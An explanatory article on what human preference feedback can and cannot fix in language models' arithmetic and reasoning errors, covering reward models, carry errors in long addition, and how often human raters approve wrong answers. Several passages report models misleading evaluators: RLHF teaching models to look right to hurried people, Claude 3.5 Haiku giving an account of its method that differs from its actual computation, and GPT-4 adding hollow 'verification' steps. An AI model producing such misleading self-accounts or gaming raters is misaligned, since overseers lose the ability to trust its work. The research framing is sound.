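# Arithmetic and Reasoning Errors in Language Models: What Human Preference Feedback Can and Cannot Correct

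## How preference feedback trains a model, and what it would need to correct a wrong sum

A large language model predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. Chat assistants built on these models write fluently, but they still sometimes multiply two numbers wrongly or draw a conclusion that does not follow. Developers train them partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the one they prefer, and training then shifts the model towards the sort of answer that people pick.

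A common view is that human preference feedback cannot correct mistakes in calculation and logic, because someone can pick the better-looking answer without noticing that its sum is wrong. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) reports a version of this view as conventional wisdom, namely that preferences between finished answers are too noisy to teach reasoning. How far this view can be right depends on how training uses those preferences.

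### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text rather than answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline for gambling law and a definition of the year 2009. In instruction tuning, developers then train the model to predict good answers to questions, and it learns to reply and stop.

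Training on preference feedback began around 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers applied it to language within a few years. Most later work follows the recipe in OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which turned the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as raters and tuned the model on roughly 13,000 prompts with answers written by the raters. For another 33,000 prompts, the raters ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Nobody told the raters which answer was correct, and most prompts, such as requests for a story or some ideas, had no correct answer.

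People are too slow to grade every answer a model writes in training, so the team used the comparisons to train a second language model, called a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that raters would probably like. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, InstructGPT wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts. The reward model scored them without any human grading, and an algorithm adjusted InstructGPT to make high-scoring answers more likely.

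The method worked very well at producing answers that people prefer. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. This result is also a reason to be careful about what preferences measure, because nobody thinks the smaller model was more capable.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

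The reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons known as the Bradley–Terry model. Every answer has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand form depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either response. If A scores 1 point higher, the rater has about a 73% chance of picking it, and if A scores 2 points higher, about an 88% chance. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

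Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out. No particular score means "correct". If raters see two wrong answers to a sum and prefer the neater one, it gets the higher score, and the scores do not show that both answers are wrong.

The reward model also fits raters' preferences only roughly. Pairs of InstructGPT raters agreed about 73% of the time, and the reward model predicted raters' choices with about 72% accuracy. These figures measure agreement about which response is better across a broad mix of prompts, but they don't measure how often raters were right on questions that have a correct answer.

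### The penalised objective and its solution

Reinforcement learning could simply chase the highest score. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective, which in plainer notation is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

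KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here, it is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability after training and its probability before, taken over answers that the trained model writes. The number β sets the weight of the penalty, so a large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small β allows larger changes that increase reward. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for the kind of text it was fitted on. The penalty also stops the trained model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

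The objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best trained model gives each answer y the probability

new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take each answer's starting probability, multiply it by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale. Rafailov and colleagues used this solution to train on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model, and their method, DPO, has become a common substitute for the reinforcement-learning stage.

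Combining the two formulas gives the odds of a right answer against a wrong one after training. They equal the odds before training multiplied by r^(1/β), where r is the odds that a rater prefers the right answer. Suppose the starting model, asked for 17 × 24, answers 408 (right) 20% of the time and 398 (wrong) the other 80%. The table gives the share of right answers after ideal training, assuming the reward model matches the raters' preferences perfectly.

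| How often raters prefer 408 to 398 | β = 1 | β = ½ | β = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 43% | 69% | 95% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 8% | 3% | 0.3% |

Raters don't need to be very accurate. If they prefer the right answer three times in four, training with a weak enough penalty (a small β) can turn a model that is usually wrong into one that is nearly always right. If they cannot tell the right answer from the wrong one, no value of β helps. If they prefer the wrong answer, perhaps for its layout or confident tone, the same optimisation makes the right answer rare.

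### A rater problem or a capability failure

Preference feedback can correct a wrong sum only if raters rank right answers above wrong ones more often than not and the model sometimes produces the right answer. If raters don't rank right above wrong, the failure is a rater problem, meaning that the model could do better but the feedback doesn't reward it for doing so. If the model can't reliably produce the right answer and rewarding it for doing so wouldn't be enough, the failure is one of capability. Better raters would fix a rater problem but not a capability failure.

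This is because the solution formula multiplies starting probabilities, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. Language models give every answer a probability above zero, but a very small probability has nearly the same result. If the starting model writes 408 once in a million attempts, the most favourable cell of the table (75% and β = ¼) raises that to about 81 in a million. Real training helps even less, because the algorithm learns only from answers the model writes during training and can't reward one that never appears.

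Lambert describes a clear case of this in training where a program marks answers right or wrong. When a model fails a problem on every attempt, all its attempts get the same mark, so it can't learn from comparing them. The same is true when it always succeeds, so many developers keep only the problems that their starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Preference feedback is arguably worse for problems the model always fails, because people still like some wrong answers more than others, and training teaches the model to write the wrong answers they like most.

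Training can still reduce capability failure, however. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so practice on problems it sometimes solves can make it better at others. How much better is disputed. On what Lambert calls the elicitation view, everything after pretraining draws out abilities that the base model already has. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the later stages and left most of the pretraining unchanged. But he expects the elicitation view to hold only for light training of this kind. He also rejects the stronger claim that the later stages teach only style, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to write out long reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests.

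Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time judges it correct, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score. This improves correctness only to the extent that the score reflects people's judgement and their judgement is accurate, and people do overlook subtle errors.

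### Why a wrong sum is harder to see than a rude reply

Lambert illustrates what preference feedback is good at with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation. One bluntly tells the user to stop overthinking it, and the other warmly suggests a quick practice run. A rater can choose between them just by reading them. The rater's reaction is also close to what training is meant to improve, because whether a reply is rude depends almost entirely on whether most readers find it rude.

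Errors of substance are different, and they differ from one another in what it takes to catch them:

- **A calculation slip**, such as 17 × 24 = 398, looks exactly like a correct line. The rater has to redo the sum. This takes effort and no special knowledge, and a calculator makes it trivial.
- **A logical gap** is a step that does not follow from the ones before it, as when a solution divides by a quantity that might be zero. Each statement may look fine in isolation, so the rater has to follow the whole argument, and in advanced work may not be able to.
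- **A false fact**, such as a wrong date for a treaty, does not yield to recalculation or close reading at all. The rater has to know better or look it up.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) note in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that a single logical error is enough to derail a much longer solution. They also note that models regularly reach the right final answer by incorrect reasoning, so even a rater who checks the answer against a key can approve a bad argument.

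Raters in the InstructGPT project were told to take truthfulness into account, but where the aims of training conflicted, helpfulness to the user came first. For evaluation, they also filled in a form about each answer, with boxes for problems including failure to follow the instruction, made-up information, sexual or violent content, and harmful advice. The form had no box for a wrong calculation or an invalid step and didn't prompt raters to look for one, though a rater who spotted such an error could lower the overall quality score.

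### How strong the claim is, and what would test it

The modest version of the claim that human feedback cannot correct such errors is that hurried raters miss things and the reward model reproduces their mistakes. Zhao and colleagues go much further, proving that even unlimited preference data from raters who never make a mistake can leave a model far short of the best that its existing abilities allow.

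Zhao and colleagues treat a pretrained model as having a fixed set of abilities, and later training as learning which of them to apply to each question. A comparison records which answer was better, but not by how much. For example, suppose a model can either answer directly or check its work first, and raters compare the two approaches on ten problems. On seven, both give the right answer, and raters slightly prefer the direct one because it is shorter. On the other three, only checking gives the right answer. Raters therefore prefer the direct answer on most of the problems, even though checking gets all ten right and answering directly gets only seven. Zhao and colleagues show that for any starting model and any method of learning from rankings, there is some goal for which the trained model falls short by an amount that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of abilities,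 provided there are far more possible questions than abilities.

The Bradley–Terry model can infer how much better one answer is from how often raters disagree, if they split evenly over small differences and agree over large ones. The proof assumes that raters' choices never vary, which removes this information. Zhao and colleagues doubt that the information is dependable even with real raters, because nobody can verify that disagreement tracks the size of the difference in the way the formula requires.

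They also tested this on 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. For each, they picked two correct answers, one in which the model doubled back and one in which it did not, and a substantial majority of the judgements went against doubling back. This is weak evidence about people, because the judge was another language model, Gemini 2.0 Pro. The theorem guarantees that some troublesome goal exists, but it does not show that correct arithmetic is one. One remedy the paper suggests is to have raters declare a tie unless one answer is significantly better, which it says can work where success is a matter of yes or no, as it clearly is for a sum. The theorem therefore seems more threatening for open-ended research than for long multiplication, where the argument depends mostly on the modest claim about raters.

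The remaining questions are factual. Can people see these errors when they judge answers? Does training on their judgements make the problem worse by rewarding wrong answers that look right? If preferences are the wrong tool, what works instead?

The main alternatives change what the feedback is about. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, takes its reward from an automatic check, such as a match with the known answer or a program passing its tests. It is the approach behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. An automatic check of the final answer is hard to exploit when the checker is sound, as *VeriGate* (2026) observes, but it gives no direct information about which steps were useful. Feedback on steps supplies that information, usually through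 another learned model, which can be biased or exploited. It is also expensive to collect. Lightman and colleagues could grade final answers to their mathematics problems by program, but they found no simple way to automate the grading of steps, so they had to pay people to do it.

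## Adding two long numbers: how capable models still go wrong

Calculation slips are the easiest of these errors to study, because researchers can generate thousands of random sums and check every digit of the answers with a program. In *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues did this at Google with models released by 2025. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers, making 10,000 sums, and sent each model the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B.

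The researchers removed any commas from the reply and accepted it if any string of digits in it exactly matched the correct sum. This marking was generous, because a reply that gave the right sum and then a different one still passed.

Accuracy dropped well below 100% for every model as the numbers grew, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code. Most of the models already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits, while GPT-5 still got most of its sums right near 100 digits. The decline was uneven, and models sometimes did better on longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones.

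### How much the models could reason first

Many recent models write intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer, and the user may never see it. The instruction "Write just the answer" restricts the visible reply but does not necessarily stop the model from reasoning first. This matters a great deal for long addition, because a model that can reason first can work through the columns from the right and then copy out the result. Otherwise, it has to begin with the leftmost digit.

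GPT-4o and Gemma 3 have no separate reasoning stage. For the other models, Bie and colleagues report neither a reasoning setting nor how much reasoning took place. Even a stated setting might not show whether a model reasoned, since *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that several providers apply reasoning whatever the customer requests. The Google experiment therefore measures how models perform when asked for a bare answer, which may be well below their best.

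Reasoning doesn't always prevent addition errors, though. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, evaluated language models on a range of tasks, including binary addition. With reasoning disabled, none of the models reached the 90% pass mark for addition at the largest size. With reasoning enabled, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks, but not binary addition.

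### Newer models with room to reason

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), a preprint from the MIT Media Lab, provides the best evidence on later models. On 31 October 2026, Mohsenvand gave several models 20 sums at each of five lengths. Reasoning was set to high, and each reply could use up to 32,768 tokens (the short chunks of text a model reads and writes). The table shows how many of the 20 each model got exactly right.

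| Model | 10 digits | 30 digits | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 20 | 20 | 17 | 6 | 0 |

The top three models made no mistakes at the lengths where the 2025 models struggled. The sample is small, so a model that gets 60 out of 60 sums right could still have an error rate of nearly 5%. Mohsenvand also did not run these three models without reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reasoning and how much from better models. Still, it would be wrong to cite the February result as a limit on what frontier models can do.

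Nine of Gemini's 13 errors came from running out of tokens, which is obvious to the user. But all seven errors by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were complete answers, well within the token limit and in the same form as the correct ones. These wrong answers differed from the true sum in 1 to 637 digits.

### Shifted numbers and misjudged carries

Schoolchildren learn to add long numbers by writing one under the other, adding each column from the right, and carrying a 1 whenever a column reaches 10. Bie and colleagues found that most of the wrong answers in their experiment look like the result of one of two mistakes in this procedure.

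In a misalignment error, one of the numbers has slid sideways. Here is a correct sum, followed by the same sum with the first number one place too far to the left:

```
   482615          4826150
 + 317204        +  317204
 --------        ---------
   799819          5143354
```

The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched the sum at any shift of up to ten places in either direction. A random string of digits would meet this test about 0.002% of the time.

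The size of the shift seems to depend on how software splits numbers into tokens before the model processes them. GPT-5's tokeniser groups digits in threes from the left and puts any one or two remaining digits in a shorter last group. It splits 482615 into 482 and 615, but 4826150 into 482, 615 and 0, so the group 615 stands for 615 in the first number and 6,150 in the second. GPT-5 was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group.

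GPT-4o also groups digits in threes, and Claude Opus 4.1 appears to. For both, the most common shift was three places. The Gemini and Gemma models, which appear to take digits one at a time, usually shifted by one place. Bie and colleagues also cite Singh and Strouse (2024), who made GPT-4 more accurate by inserting separators that force grouping from the right. But grouping can't be the whole explanation, because the models with single-digit tokens tended to make more misalignment errors overall.

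A close carry error occurs in the digit to the left of a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry into that column. In 253 + 342 = 595, the middle column is 5 + 4 = 9, so nothing carries, and a model that carries anyway starts its answer with 6. In 253 + 352 = 605, the middle column is 5 + 5 = 10, and a model that misses the carry starts its answer with 5.

Models get long sums wrong partly because they write the answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left. This means the first digit can depend on the last column. For example, 4444446 + 5555553 is 9999999, but 4444447 + 5555553 is 10000000. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, Van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found that models anticipate carries fairly well when adding two numbers, but go wrong when a relevant carry emerges later in the sum. Adding more numbers at once, as in 147 + 245 + 312 + 104, makes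 carries less predictable and errors much more frequent.

Misalignment and close carries together accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Misalignment was the more common of the two for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, while Claude Opus 4.1 made more close-carry errors. Some models also wrote runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and occasionally ran to thousands of digits.

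### Why small error rates add up

Bie and colleagues offer a simple model of the close carry errors. Suppose a language model handles every ordinary column correctly, and at each close carry has a probability p of going wrong, whatever happened at the others. If the sum has n close carries, the chance that the whole answer is right is

(1 − p)^n

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and nine add up to 10, so 19% of columns are close carries if nothing is carried in. A carried 1 leaves the share unchanged, because the pairs that matter are then the nine that add up to 8 and the ten that add up to 9. A 40-digit sum has 40 × 0.19 = 7.6 close carries on average. With p at 1%, the chance of a fully correct answer is 0.99^7.6, or about 93%. The same calculation gives these figures for other lengths and error rates:

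| p | 10 digits | 40 digits | 100 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 68% | 38% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 98% | 93% | 83% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99.2% | 98% | 83% |

A model that handles each close carry with 99% reliability still gets about one in six 100-digit sums wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 out of 20 thousand-digit sums right, which would require an error rate of about 0.03% per close carry. That figure is only illustrative because Mohsenvand did not sort the errors by type.

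To test the model, Bie and colleagues selected problems with exactly 15 close carries and recorded where the first error occurred. If a language model has the same independent chance p of missing each close carry, the chance that it gets i of them right and then misses the next is p(1 − p)^i. The results were often near this prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely to fail at the last close carry than the formula predicts, and GPT-5 made too few of these errors to provide much evidence for or against it.

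Earlier work on small networks trained only on arithmetic gives some reason to doubt that errors at different carries are independent. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports that nearly all of such networks' failures in 20-digit addition involved at least three carries, including two in a row.

### What happens inside the model

A wrong answer that looks like a missed carry doesn't prove that the model was doing column addition. To find out how models do arithmetic, some researchers have traced circuits, the parts of a network that produce a particular behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) did this mainly for Llama models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. According to Bie and colleagues' summary, a sum activates several independent and individually flawed mechanisms that each make the correct answer more likely, but no single procedure guarantees it.

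Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a similar account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the total while another determines from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. A rater who relied on that explanation would misunderstand how the model got the answer.

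These studies concern short sums, and Nikankin and colleagues looked only at answers that fit in a single token. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reasonably objects that the circuits found so far may be incidental to how models add, because carrying is essential to addition and remains hard even for frontier models.

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models' answers to see whether they had learned the rule for addition. They reasoned that a system that has learned it should still be able to add when unfamiliar symbols replace the digits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% of ordinary sums right but only 7.5% of sums in symbols, and DeepSeek-V3 fell from 98.9% to 16.1%. The order of the numbers shouldn't matter either, but with random sampling turned off, Llama 3.1 8B solved A + B and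 failed on B + A for 13,324 of 50,000 pairs.

Yan and colleagues conclude that models match patterns instead of applying rules, which seems too strong. The symbol test also requires the model to decode an invented notation, and many people who can add would make mistakes doing that. In the order test, Llama 3.1 8B got only about 43% of its sums right, so many mismatches would appear even if its errors were random. The results do show that skill with ordinary digits transfers poorly to anything else.

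Mohsenvand's own system suggests that much of the difficulty lies in keeping track of the calculation. Mohsenvand trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, to add one column at a time. A conventional program handled the parts where the larger models had gone wrong. It lined up the numbers, moved from column to column and put each carry into the model's input for the next step. There are only 242 possible columns, counting blanks, and the model learned all of them. With this help it got all 100 sums right, up to 1,000 digits, whereas the original model had got none.

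### What a rater would have to notice

In principle, training on preferences can teach addition. Yan and colleagues applied DPO, which trains a model directly on comparisons between answers, to Qwen2.5-7B. They labelled the model's correct answers as preferred and its incorrect ones as rejected, and accuracy on ordinary sums rose from 83.0% to 95.3%. Accuracy on sums written in symbols stayed below 1%, so the model had not learned a general rule. No human judged these answers, because the researchers already knew the correct sums, whereas a person comparing two answers has to work out which is right.

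Here is a 40-digit sum with two proposed answers:

```
    3,141,592,653,589,793,238,462,643,383,279,502,884,197
  + 2,718,281,828,459,045,235,360,287,471,352,662,497,757

A   5,859,874,482,048,838,473,822,930,854,632,165,381,954
B   5,859,874,482,048,838,473,822,920,854,632,165,381,954
```

A is correct. B misses one carry, where 3 + 7 makes 10, so it has 920 where A has 930. B is wrong by ten quadrillion, but it has the right length, and its first 23 and last 16 digits are correct. Someone who saw only B could estimate the total or check the final digit without noticing the error. Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors in sums of 40 to 80 digits typically changed only a few digits, while misalignment errors tended to change many.

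Raters can catch some of these errors with rough checks, but they have to suspect an error before trying one. Estimating catches the misaligned sum above, because 480,000 plus 320,000 cannot be five million. Casting out nines, which compares the sums of the digits, catches the missed carry in B but never a pure misalignment, because shifting a number sideways doesn't change its digits.

A rater comparing two answers side by side will often find no error because both are correct. If a model gets 93% of 40-digit sums right and writes two independent answers to the same sum, both will be correct about 86% of the time. The rater's choice then can't reflect a difference in arithmetic accuracy and may reflect layout or tone instead. Only about 13% of pairs contain one right answer and one wrong one. In those, a rater who compares the answers digit by digit can see where they differ and check that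 column and a few to its right.

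## People checking short answers: the 2024 reliability study

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to judge single answers from language models, with no second answer for comparison, on tasks that included addition. They also measured how the answers changed as developers made models larger and tuned them to follow instructions. The models date from 2020 to 2023, so their error rates are out of date. The results about people are still useful, because there is little reason to think that people have become better at checking sums since then.

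### Five tasks and three kinds of answer

The study covered 32 models: ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from the BigScience project's open BLOOM series. Some were base models, and developers had tuned the rest on instructions, human feedback or both. Each model answered questions from five tasks, with 15 wordings of every question.

| Task | Questions | Example | Expected failure rate |
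|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers of up to 100 digits | 3,142 | 24427 + 7120 | 35% |
| Anagrams of 3 to 20 letters | 1,570 | ngiotuq | 50% |
| Geography | 2,341 | The largest city within 98 km of Altea | 93% |
| Multiple-choice science | 1,544 | What shining a light through a diamond can do | 37% |
| Reformatting information | 730 | Extract the domain from an email address | 39% |

The last column shows the share of people who would fail, as estimated by survey respondents. Zhou and colleagues looked for a measurable feature of each task that tracked these estimates. For addition, the number of carries tracked them best. The sum in the table has one carry. For the sum of a 22-digit and a 20-digit number, the estimated failure rate was 99%. These figures come from a fitted curve, so small differences between them mean little.

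A program then sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. An avoidant answer could be a refusal, a hedge, or text that didn't answer the question.

### From no answer to a wrong answer

Larger and more heavily tuned models gave more correct answers, but they also tended to give more incorrect ones because avoidant answers became rare. In the GPT series, avoidance fell drastically between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, and it almost disappeared in GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues found only a few weak correlations between question difficulty and avoidance, although ideally a model would decline more often as questions got harder.

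Much of the base models' avoidance was text that nobody could interpret as an answer, like the rambling continuation from Llama 3.1 described earlier, so it isn't evidence of caution. Still, a user who asks for a sum and gets gibberish knows that something has gone wrong, without the checking needed to catch a plausible wrong number.

The GPT series only partly separates the effects of size and tuning. The largest GPT-3 model and its three tuned successors, including text-davinci-003, all have 175 billion parameters, but the study included no tuned versions of the smaller GPT-3 models and gives no size for GPT-4. The LLaMA and BLOOM series allow a better comparison because three LLaMA-2 models and six BLOOM models each came in a base version and a tuned version with the same pretraining and number of parameters. Tuned models avoided far fewer questions than base models and gave far more incorrect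 answers. Larger base models gave more correct answers than smaller ones, but also considerably more incorrect ones. Among tuned models, extra size raised the share of correct answers without reducing the share of incorrect ones.

Preference feedback can't be the whole cause, because Zhou and colleagues report the same pattern in the tuned BLOOM models, which learned from a large collection of tasks without human preferences. Training a model to reply in the form of an answer therefore seems enough to replace avoidance with error. Preference feedback may make this worse because, the researchers note, tuning has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. But comparing Meta's chat models with their base versions can't isolate the effect of RLHF, since the chat models also had other kinds of tuning.

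The models also did not become dependable on easy questions. GPT-4's gains over its predecessor came mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the easiest level. Zhou and colleagues describe the frustration of a user whose model adds 50-digit numbers successfully and then fails at "Add 3913 and 92". Such errors are easy to miss, because a person with limited time would naturally check the hard sums and skip the easy ones.

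Many of these results are out of date for newer models. Pablo Haya Coll, a researcher in computational linguistics quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), pointed out that the journal had received the paper in June 2023. He tried its example prompts on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues separately published examples of newer models making mistakes. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They chose these examples by hand and gave no error rates, so the examples show that such failures still happened but not how often. For addition, the tests of later models in the previous section are much better evidence.

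### What the public approved

In a second survey, people marked each of the models' answers as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. Zhou and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, and paid them £9 an hour. Most were not experts in the subjects of the questions.

The dangerous mistake here is judging a wrong answer to be correct. The researchers hoped to find a range of easy questions in which models made few errors and people caught most of those. They found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. In geography, science and reformatting, people approved too many wrong answers even when the questions were easy. As questions got harder, models made more errors, but people did not reject more answers.

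The article plots the rates of false approval as curves and gives no percentages in its text. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, people typically judged between 10% and 40% of wrong answers to be right, but Engadget's range does not separate addition from the other tasks. The study's finding on addition is therefore fairly narrow. People were good at catching wrong answers to easy sums, but not good enough on harder ones for the researchers to call them a safeguard.

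Zhou and colleagues interpret people's failure to reject more of the answers to hard problems as over-reliance, but there may be a more charitable explanation. A 20-digit sum is hard for a person but easy for a calculator, so someone who thinks of a language model as a kind of calculator has no reason to trust it less when the numbers get longer.

Even a false approval rate of 40% would leave raters useful for training. Suppose a rater approves right answers with probability t and wrong answers with probability f. Given one of each, the rater judges them separately, picks the one that passes, and tosses a coin if both pass or both fail. The probability of picking the right answer is then

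½ + (t − f)/2

If we assume t is 90%, the rater picks the right answer 75% of the time when f is 40%, and 90% of the time when f is 10%. By the calculation in the first section, an accuracy of 75% can be enough to make a usually wrong model nearly always right.

The average can mislead, though. A rate of 40% might mean that 40% of raters accept each wrong answer, in which case most raters would still favour the right answer every time. Or it might mean that nearly all raters accept 40% of the wrong answers and none accept the rest. Training would then remove only the obvious errors, because raters would approve the others as readily as correct answers. Nearly everyone probably misses a dropped carry in the middle of a long sum unless they redo it.

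### Mathematicians who were unsure of the problem

In *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built a platform called CheckMate, where people with some mathematical training, from undergraduates to professors, tried to prove theorems with help from InstructGPT, ChatGPT or GPT-4. Participants didn't know which model they were using. The 54 problems came from six areas of undergraduate mathematics. Participants first said how confident they were that they could solve a problem alone. After talking to the model, they rated each of its replies from 0 to 6 for correctness and for helpfulness.

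Some participants who had little confidence in their own ability gave wrong replies full marks for correctness. The article doesn't say how often this happened, and the sample was small, with 261 exchanges from 25 entries. Each participant rated only their own conversation. Collins and colleagues suggest having outsiders judge the same conversations, which would give a proper estimate of how often people approve wrong replies.

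Ratings of correctness and helpfulness were strongly correlated (0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation), perhaps because people find correct mathematics helpful. But the same person gave both ratings, so people may also have been more willing to rate a reply as correct when it seemed helpful.

Participants sometimes noticed errors in a reply but still found it helpful. One reply scored 2 for correctness, meaning it had multiple critical errors, but 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a correct proof and named a theorem that would be useful if applied properly. This is a sensible way to judge an assistant, but it would be a problem in preference feedback because raters may choose an answer they know contains a mistake.

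### Why people miss the errors

A hard anagram is easier to check than to solve. People expected about 97% of others to fail to unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone who sees the answer "acknowledgements" can confirm it by crossing off letters. A long sum has no such shortcut, so confirming every digit takes as much work as solving it. This probably explains why the public could check a wider range of anagrams than of sums.

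The errors are also local, like the missed carry in the 40-digit sum. In a proof, one bad step can sit among many good ones, and it may resemble a step that would be valid elsewhere. William Hart, a number theorist who took part in the CheckMate project, asked GPT-4 to show that

3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + …)))

GPT-4 kept treating the expression under each square root as the same, but in Hart's problem the multiplier changes from layer to layer. The shortcut works for √(2 + √(2 + √(2 + …))), where every layer is identical, so a reader who remembers it from there might accept it here. The check takes one line, but only a reader who already doubts the step would think to do it. If every root equaled 3, the right-hand side would be √(1 + 2 × 3) = √7, not 3.

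Expertise makes a reader more likely to doubt a model's answer. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, asked GPT-4 to construct mathematical examples with particular properties. It often gave a wrong example, followed by a justification with flaws that he considered very obvious to a trained mathematician. He also noticed that it tended to add pointless verification. It would "verify" that a matrix was symmetric by writing it next to its transpose and remarking that the two were identical, or write out a matrix product and its result with no working in between. Lines like these may lead a less experienced reader to think the answer has already been checked.

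Someone reading a finished solution can follow its steps and ask only whether each one seems reasonable, without having to choose the steps themselves. Collins and colleagues warn of "lazy checking" and of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an output because a machine produced it. A confident tone may add to the effect. Asking the model to check its own work is also risky. In *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted mathematics, the AI presented an incorrect formula with complete confidence and then confirmed it when asked to verify it. The study recommends expert checking and treats a conflict between numerical tests and the theory as a warning sign.

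The other difficulty is time, because each error takes longer to find as models improve. Suppose a model gets 99% of long sums right and a rater needs two minutes to redo each one. On average, the rater will spend 200 minutes, or £30 at the survey's rate of pay, for every error found. A rater who approves everything without looking will be right 99% of the time. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) suggests that people might stop checking facts if AI is accurate often enough. This is a journalist's conjecture, not an experimental result, but raters do have an incentive to check less.

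### Can't anyone with a calculator check a sum?

People can catch errors in short sums. Anyone who types 17 × 24 into a phone will see that the answer is 408, so a rater who approves 398 has made no serious attempt to check.

The article doesn't say whether the people in the public survey were allowed to use a calculator or how long they had. They answered online, so most presumably had a calculator on their device, but we don't know how many used it.

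Longer sums are awkward to check even with a calculator, because many ordinary calculators show only about ten or twelve digits. In the 40-digit sum from the previous section, the wrong answer first differs from the right one at the 24th digit, so such a calculator would display both as roughly 5.859874482 × 10³⁹. A rater who trusted the display would approve the wrong answer with more confidence than before. The rater could instead add the numbers in five blocks of up to nine digits, carrying between blocks by hand, or use a programming language that handles whole numbers of any length. Both methods work, but the rater has to know that the ordinary calculator isn't enough.

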